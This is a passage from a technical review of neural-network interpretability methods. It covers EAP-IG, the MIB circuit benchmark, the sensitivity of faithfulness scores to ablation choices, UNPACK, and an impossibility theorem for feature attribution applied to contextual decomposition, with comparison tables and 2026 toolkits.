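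Each of these methods scores all the tokens with about as much computation as two passes through the network. CD was not in the comparison and would need a separate pass for each token. Jumelet and colleagues had used CD to study verb agreement, but in an LSTM, so their results can't show how it would have compared with the other methods here.

### Better gradients for circuits

EAP, the fast method for finding circuits, has the same weakness as gradient times input. It misses a connection if the loss happens to be flat at the clean input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the gradient over inputs between the corrupted and the clean one, as integrated gradients does. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

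$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted inputs, $z$ and $z'$ are the two inputs as token vectors, and $L$ is the loss. Five steps are enough, so the method takes roughly five times as long as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, for which EAP's gradients are all zero.

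On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and often more so, even though both methods' circuits contained mostly the same heads and MLPs as the reference circuits. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap with a known circuit cannot replace measuring faithfulness. This weakens CD-T's main result against ACDC and EAP, its agreement with circuits found by hand, though Hsu and colleagues also measured faithfulness.

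### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared circuit methods on four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Judging a method by a single circuit depends on the size the researcher happens to choose, so they measured faithfulness $f$ at many sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the network's edges, their two scores are

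$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well, even when they outperform the full model. CMD measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so lower is better, and a circuit that leaves out heads that hurt task performance scores worse. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and used AUC to measure how well each method ranked its edges.

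The table gives the AUC for the known circuit, then CMD for some of the ordinary models. UGS learns a mask over the edges. The information flow routes method keeps an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, and uses no interventions.

| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen 2.5, IOI | Llama 3.1, easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
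| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |

EAP-IG averaged over inputs is the best method overall. It is no better than EAP on the GPT-2 task, as measured by CMD, which supports Hsu and colleagues' decision to leave it out of their CD-T experiments. But it is far better than EAP on Qwen, so that decision would be hard to defend for other models.

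Patching every edge measures exactly what EAP estimates, yet it is the worst method on the known circuit and the best on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it because it is slow. They also note that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. This is the same problem of interactions, but between parts of a network instead of words. The known circuit is a single test in a specially trained model, but the table shows that a method can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

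The benchmark does not include CD-T. Methods that score whole heads are at a disadvantage on it, because including a head counts as including every edge that leaves it. CD-T scores whole heads, so it would probably have the same disadvantage.

Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of several methods raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team did well by discarding edges whose scores were positive on some samples and negative on others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise cites evidence that gradient-based scores vary widely between inputs. A few examples are therefore not enough reason to trust EAP or EAP-IG.

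A fast method can also serve as a first filter. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution patching to discard most of the network, then runs a slower pruning method on what is left. This was 46% faster than the baseline algorithms, with no loss of faithfulness. It also kept the S-Inhibition Heads, which attribution patching alone drops from very small circuits. CD-T also has trouble with these heads, which act through queries.

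### How the ablation changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues tested the hand-found IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of heads outside it with averages, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the test with small changes in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). When they ablated edges instead of heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they used activations from another sentence instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position. Some variants gave scores below zero.

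The score depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Scores also vary widely between prompts, so a circuit can match the full model on average while failing on many individual prompts. The docstring circuits in the CD-T study had this problem.

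Miller and colleagues then asked whether the choice of ablation changes which circuit is correct. They used tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a known program rather than trained. One of these computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with zeros destroys the information, so the edge must belong to the circuit, but replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, so the edge can be left out. Three discovery algorithms had appeared to fail on this model because the reference circuit was based on replacing activations with zeros. When Miller and colleagues instead used a reference circuit based on the same ablation as the algorithms, all three recovered it perfectly.

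CD-T scores a head's deviation from its average, so it ignores anything the head contributes equally to every input. That suits circuits tested by replacing activations with their averages, like the IOI circuit. Researchers tested the greater-than and docstring circuits by patching in activations from other inputs, so CD-T's agreement with those circuits may partly reflect how well the two kinds of ablation match.

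### Reading three answers from one graph

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, try to replace separate methods for token scores, circuits and connections with a single method, UNPACK. It builds one graph from a single forward pass and derives all three from that graph, without gradients, training or corrupted inputs.

UNPACK treats heads and MLPs as lookups. A head selects among token positions using its attention weights, and an MLP selects among its neurons using their activations. Write $\phi_i$ for the weight on entry $i$ and $U_i$ for the vector stored there. If a component has credit $I$, entry $i$ receives

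$$I_i = I \cdot \frac{\phi_i\,\langle U_i, d\rangle}{\sum_k \phi_k\,\langle U_k, d\rangle}$$

where $d$ is the direction of interest, at first the one that raises the target's logit. The angle brackets measure how far a vector points in that direction. (The software keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero.) UNPACK then passes the credit to the earlier components that produced the entry, and repeats the process down to the input tokens. At each head, a third of the credit goes through the queries, a third through the keys and a third through the values.

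This gives credit to components that only redirect attention. In GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition Heads typically ranked first among the heads feeding the Name Mover Heads' queries, and they appeared in every run. They typically ranked tenth among the heads feeding the keys. This matches what Wang and colleagues had found by patching. But the rankings leave out heads in the first layer, some of which would otherwise outrank the right ones, and the researchers chose the equal three-way split rather than measuring it.

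Chen and colleagues also checked the connection strengths against ablation in five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed one component's output from the input to later attention blocks or MLPs and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between connection strength and this drop in performance was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. These correlations are high, and the method works at a scale where nobody has published a comparable test of CD-T. However, the test is somewhat forgiving because the researchers chose about five components per layer, spread across the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank correctly than a random selection.

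Token scores were tested by zeroing the vectors of input tokens in order of importance, then comparing the result with that of zeroing them in reverse order. The gap in the target's probability was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for information flow routes and 0.066 for AttnLRP. UNPACK therefore did about as well as the best specialised method in this test.

Chen and colleagues use "interaction" to mean the strength of a connection between two components, not a joint effect like the one in "not good". UNPACK fixes the attention weights and activations before it divides the credit, so its token scores add up and can't show such effects.

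The researchers also found a clear case where a component's share of the output differs from its causal effect. Components in the first layer got high credit on every prompt. When the researchers switched to sentences with three different names, which remove the IOI task, the first-layer components still got high credit, while the heads known to matter for the task often no longer did. The first layer seems to act like a bias. Although the method works from one prompt, the researchers needed a matching set of prompts without the task to show which credit was specific to it.

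### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how a network responds to changes. The user sees only the scores and must decide between two descriptions of the network, such as "the output is flat near this input" and "the output rises with feature $j$". The proof has four premises:

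1. The method is complete. The feature scores add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$: $\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$.
2. The method is linear. If the network is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The baseline extends outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A black image is usually far enough from a photograph to meet this condition.
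4. The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

It follows that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all networks that fit the first description, and sensitivity is the lowest probability over all networks that fit the second. A coin toss gives ½ for both without using the scores.

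The reason is simple. Completeness ties the score to the distance between two outputs, while the user is asking about the shape of the function near one of them. Take an input of 2, a baseline of 0 and these two small networks:

$$f_0(x) = \tfrac23\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5)\big], \qquad f_1(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5)$$

Both functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives $x$ a score of 1 in both. But $f_0$ is flat around $x = 2$, while $f_1$ has a slope of 2 there, so the gradient distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds on questions about small enough changes to the input, whereas integrated gradients and Shapley values can fail.

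### Does the theorem reach CD?

CD fails the theorem's first premise, completeness, which requires the scores of all the features to add up to the output. CD's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to the output in each run, but CD computes each feature's score in a separate run, and these scores may not add up to the output. For example, in the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{lesion} - \text{patch})$, with contributions of 3 and −2, CD gives the lesion 3 and the patch 0, although the output is 1.

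The user could instead count $\beta$ as the score of one group and $\gamma$ as the score of everything else. In a ReLU network without biases or max-pooling, this pair meets the first two premises for a baseline of zero. But the fourth premise fails, because doubling every input to such a network doubles its output, so its slope can't always change where the proof requires.

Escaping the theorem doesn't make CD reliable for this purpose. In both $f_0$ and $f_1$, the only feature is $x$, so the revised rules assign it every bias and its CD score is 1 in both networks. Other features can enter through neurons of their own without changing this. CD scores therefore can't guarantee a better answer than guessing about whether the output is sensitive to $x$. (This argument applies the published CD rules to the theorem and does not come from a published paper.)

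The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, testing whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. They did not test CD.

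The result matters most to people who use a score to decide whether a network depends on a spurious feature, as in CDEP. It matters less to someone who wants to know how an LSTM combined two phrases, since that question isn't about small changes. For questions about changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the changes and running the model. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to ten pixels more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the network's output can't change too steeply. SPEX needs about as many runs for a short text.

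### The methods side by side

The table brings together the results from this comparison and from the earlier tests.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it scores | Interactions | Tests with known or expected answers | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | Tokens, pixels, neurons | No | Passed LSTM arithmetic; weak on verb agreement in Llama 3 | Quick checks, training penalties |
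| LRP, AttnLRP, ALTI-Logit | Weights and layer rules | About two passes | Tokens, internal parts | No | Good on verb agreement, but the ranking depends on the model | Ranking tokens |
| CD, ACD | Weights and layer rules | One pass per group | Any group of inputs | Yes, though the rules can hide some | Found planted letters; failed LSTM subtraction | Tracing errors to phrases, training penalties |
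| CD-T | Weights and layer rules | One pass per head and round | Heads, phrases | Only partly between heads | Agrees with hand-found circuits | Finding candidate heads |
| Shapley interactions, SPEX | Outputs only | Thousands of runs or more | Words, sentences, image patches | Yes | Shapley indices found matching brackets, given suitable replacements | Explaining closed models |
| Activation patching, ACDC | Weights and a second input | One pass per edge | Heads, MLPs, edges | ACDC partly | Patching each edge failed on the known circuit | Testing causal claims |
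| EAP, EAP-IG | Weights and a second input | A few passes | Edges | No | AUC of 0.71 to 0.81 on the known circuit | Finding circuits in large models |
| UNPACK | Weights | One pass, plus scoring | Tokens, connections, routes | No | Recovers known IOI connections | Choosing what to ablate |

Methods that need little compute score each part separately, while methods that measure joint effects need many runs. Contextual decomposition can score a group of parts in one pass, but someone has to choose the group, and the method's rules determine which joint effects the user can see.

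### Use in 2026

CD-T is available in *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from the company Lexsi Labs for finding circuits and using them to prune, edit or steer a model. It includes 13 discovery methods, and the researchers tested six of them, including CD-T, on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They recommend EAP-IG as the default.

The toolkit's version of CD-T has the advantage of needing no corrupted inputs. EAP and ACDC need a matching corrupted prompt for every example, which is hard to write for many real tasks. Hsu and colleagues' version of CD-T does use corrupted inputs, to compute the averages it subtracts, so the toolkit's version must differ. Seth and colleagues also approximate the way newer models encode token positions and the extra multiplication inside their MLPs, so results for GPT-2 may not carry over to those models.

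The interpretability company Goodfire used attribution graphs instead. An attribution graph diagrams one prediction. Its nodes are internal parts of the network, and its edges estimate how much each part contributes to later ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into many simple pieces and drew graphs of how the pieces affect one another.

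The method trains the pieces so that only a few are necessary for any prediction. For each piece, a second network estimates a necessity $g$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a number between $g$ and 1, and penalizes any change in the model's output. Some of these numbers are random, and others are chosen to change the output as much as possible. This is stricter than removing everything outside a circuit at once, because two pieces that cancel each other out seem unnecessary when both are removed, but removing only one changes the output.

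Braun and colleagues also used what they learned to edit the model's weights and change how it predicts emoticons, which shows more practical understanding than a list of scores does. But their model is tiny by current standards, and they didn't compare their method with CD. They compared it with transcoders, which approximate a network's layers with simpler functions.

Including CD-T in a toolkit makes it easier to use, but doesn't show that anyone relied on it. Neither *CircuitKIT* nor Goodfire's study shows whether a model developer or outside evaluator used CD to assess a released model in 2026.
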